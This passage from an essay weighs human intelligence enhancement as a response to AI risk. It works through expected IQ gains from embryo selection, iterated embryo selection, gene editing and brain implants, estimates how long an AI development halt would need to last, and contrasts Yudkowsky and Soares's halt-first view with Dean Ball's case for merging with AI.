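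Genetic methods largely avoid this danger, as the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen pointed out in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). Comparing many people's genomes can show which variants go with higher intelligence, but it doesn't reveal how to build an intelligent brain from scratch. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026) reports that Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at MIRI working on how to make AI safe and concluded that no one alive, including him, was smart enough to find out.

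### Choosing among embryos

Clinics already create several embryos for couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Technicians can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score would give an expected gain of 15*k*√(*v*/2) IQ points over choosing one at random. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores, and *v* is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains in the population. The formula halves *v* because the genetic variance among siblings is half that of the population. The factor *k* is the expected gap, in standard deviations, between the best of a group and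 the group's average. It rises slowly, from 0.56 for two embryos to 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom took *v* to be about one half. Research from 2011 had suggested that common genetic variants could explain at most that much. Later estimates were lower. The essayist Gwern pooled a dozen studies in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* and got about one third. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, uses a figure of 14 per cent from comparisons between siblings. These comparisons remove the effect of advantages that run in families along with the genes, such as a home full of books. The table applies the formula to all three figures.

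| Embryos to choose from | Gain if *v* is 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) | Gain if *v* is 33% (Gwern) | Gain if *v* is 14% (sceptical essay) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 12.9 |

The lower figures may be somewhat too low, because short IQ tests are unreliable and make the genetic influence look smaller than it is. Gwern's estimate of one third rises to 44 per cent after correcting for this. But all three columns assume the best genetic score that could be built from common variants, and real scores explain less. With the best score available in 2016, Gwern expected a gain of about 3 points from selecting among ten embryos.

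Few couples have ten healthy embryos. The median is around five, and the best one may die in storage or fail to implant. When Gwern modelled these losses with data from two groups of patients, the expected gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 IQ points. Even a 6-point gain would be smaller than the average 8-point difference between two IQ tests taken by the same person a month apart.

Companies advertise larger numbers. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026 that the start-up's model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the best embryo would be only about 7 points above the average, not far from the sceptic's upper limit.

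Embryo selection with a small average gain can produce many more exceptional people if enough parents use it. If every child gained 6 IQ points, about five times as many would score above 160, because so few people score that far above the average now. But only about 1 per cent of American parents used IVF in 2016. If no other parents selected embryos, and each child of the IVF parents gained the full 6 points, the number above 160 would rise by about 4 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within fifty years.

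Demand might grow. Dolan reports a study in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (2026) in which 61 per cent of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to pick between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. The gains may also go mainly to the rich. D'Agostino writes in *Optimized Offspring* (2026), an essay on editing embryos' genes, that some families are already paying for a potential genetic advantage that others can't buy.

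### Stronger methods

Benson-Tilsen wants much more than 6 points. He aims to create many people seven standard deviations, or about 105 IQ points, above average. By his rounded estimate, one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. No genetic score has been tested on anyone at that level, so predictions there extrapolate far beyond data from ordinary people.

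The best-known way to get large gains is iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post, quotes the procedure from his paper with Bostrom. A laboratory picks the best embryos, turns their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, crosses these to make new embryos and repeats the process, so nobody has to grow up between generations. If each round added the 11.5 IQ points that Shulman and Bostrom expected from choosing the best of ten embryos, nine rounds would add about 100 points in under five years. Real gains would probably shrink as selection used up the genetic variation. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children might be only distantly related to the couple raising them.

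*Iterated embryo selection*, an overview of the method, identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle. Benson-Tilsen thinks the hardest part is getting the chemical marks on the DNA right, since these control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm carry a pattern of marks that allows an embryo to develop healthily, but lab-grown ones may not. If researchers can solve this, he expects genetic methods to add at least 50 points, for perhaps $100,000 and a few months of laboratory work. That is about half of his goal, so reaching it would also require exceptional parents or donors, or much stronger selection.

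Evolution gives another reason for caution. If a simple change to the brain would have made our ancestors more intelligent without drawbacks, evolution would probably have produced it already. Benson-Tilsen thinks people can overcome this obstacle, because some of the old drawbacks may no longer matter, such as the extra food needed by a brain that uses more energy.

Gwern calculated that gene editing would do very little with the methods then available, although it sounds more direct than selection. Suppose doctors can safely make five edits, each worth 0.2 points. A variant that predicts intelligence is often only near the one that causes it, so perhaps one edit in ten would have any effect. The expected gain is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or a tenth of a point. Safely editing thousands of sites would change this, as would writing a whole genome from scratch, which Gwern very loosely expected to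 become possible between 2030 and 2040.

Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that gene editing could add at most 30 to 45 points in adults. The editing tools would have to reach many brain cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes act in childhood. He also considers wiring distant parts of a brain together, or wiring one brain to another. He thinks extra wiring within a brain would need more than a million connections to produce a major gain, whereas current implants provide fewer than 10,000.

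Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, is more optimistic about adding brain tissue. In Kitamura's mathematical model, people with implants alone fall behind AI, because their own brains must still take part in any decision that counts as theirs. People who also add organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, can keep up. But this result comes from assuming that people can keep adding useful tissue without limit.

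### How long the halt would have to last

The methods differ greatly in how soon they could produce a working researcher. The dates for the first four are Gwern's estimates from several years ago.

| Method | Estimated gain in IQ points | When it might work | Wait after that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing among about ten embryos | 6 to 11.5 at most | Now | The child has to grow up |
| Choosing among hundreds, using laboratory-made eggs | 15 to 30 | In more than 5 years | The child has to grow up |
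| Iterated embryo selection | 50 or more | In more than 10 years | The child has to grow up |
| Writing a whole genome | Potentially larger still | 2030–2040, very loosely | The child has to grow up |
| Editing adults' genes | 30 to 45 at most | Unknown | Retraining |
| Linking brain tissue electronically | Unknown | Unknown | Retraining |

*Methods for strong human germline engineering* describes several of the genetic methods as plausible within two decades. If one of them works in ten years, the first children begin research at 25, and they then need ten years to make superintelligence safe, the halt would have to last 45 years. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is not a plan for surviving "2028 or 2032", and that the AI companies have to shut down first.

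Benson-Tilsen was less insistent on this order in 2024. He wrote that there was probably enough time for the baby to grow up, and that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out". A commenter on his survey, who had researched the field for years, thought there was not nearly enough time for even one generation. AI has advanced so quickly since then that the commenter's view now looks safer to plan on.

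AI tools could bring enhancement forward by finding better genetic scores, designing more accurate editing tools or working out how to set the chemical marks on DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI built specifically for biology might help. In the example, if AI cut the ten years of laboratory work to one, the halt would still have to last 36 years, because the children would take just as long to grow up. AI could save proportionally more time with a treatment for adults. If developing the treatment took ten years and retraining people took five, followed by the same ten years of research, a tenfold speed-up in development would shorten the wait from 25 years to 16.

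This would not be enough to put enhanced people ahead of AI unless AI development were halted. The same tools would speed up AI research, and trials on patients would still take far longer than tests on software. An AI powerful enough to remove most of that delay might be the kind that the enhanced researchers were supposed to make safe.

A long halt also gets harder to enforce. Suppose the computing needed to build a dangerous AI falls by half each year because chips and methods improve. A project that needed 100,000 chips when the halt began would need one after 17 years, when the first enhanced children would still be at school. So governments would also have to stop much of this progress, which is presumably why Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt AI research as well as the building of large systems.

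Enhancement might eventually make the halt easier to keep. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues that more intelligent people would create more wealth, better medicine and cheaper energy, and so have less reason to want AGI. That is possible, but companies in the world's richest country have been among the most eager to build it. In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he considers how enhancement might instead increase the danger. Like implants, it could also make the people building AI smarter.

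The choice of method also affects how well people could correct mistakes. *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, a guide for people seeking grants in the field, favours genetic methods because they are likely to work and would also reduce disease. But it warns that they can help only future children and are harder to improve by repeated trials. A laboratory can change an implant after a few months' use, while it may take twenty years to find out how well a genetic change has worked.

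### Ball's case for joining AI

In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), the American policy writer Dean Ball almost reverses these priorities. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant, then enough of them to match a ten-person company, and later a thousand-person one. He thinks enhancing our brains is "likely the only way" to keep up with the resulting flood of information and invention.

Ball imagines that people will eventually need to set some limits on AI, but he sees no sign that anyone knows when or what kind. Because software costs nothing to copy, he argues that hard limits would require governments to police it by force anywhere in the world, destroy the data centres, or put them all under a global authority. Any of these would mean unprecedented surveillance and coercion, so he suspects that people will "roll the dice" for now.

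He wants legal protection for private data, including data from people's brains, but in this essay he doesn't propose a way to stop an AI with dangerous goals. He says the real difficulty is how people will cope with so much new capability, not whether AI will seek to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares put halting AI first and enhancing humans second, and don't aim for humans to keep pace with AI, whereas Ball puts joining AI first and leaves hard limits for later.

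His objection to a halt is serious, particularly if the halt has to last 36 or 45 years. Few governments have kept a demanding policy for that long, and this one would have to hold in every country that could build advanced AI. But even if a halt is impracticable, it doesn't follow that merging is practicable. Ball concedes that "we have no idea" whether his preferred technologies would let people keep pace. Most of those he discusses are headsets, earphones and other devices that stay outside the skull, so they would do even less than implants to speed up the brain.

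Ball's plan also assumes that the assistants will keep working for their owners. A headset that connected people more closely to an AI would, like a brain implant, be safe only if the AI already had good goals.

The two sides are closer on personal freedom than their plans suggest. Ball worries most about preserving people's ability to refuse the merge, because he doubts that markets alone would protect those who did. A halt would remove the pressure to keep up with AI, but parents who would rather not select embryos could still face pressure to do so if most other parents did.
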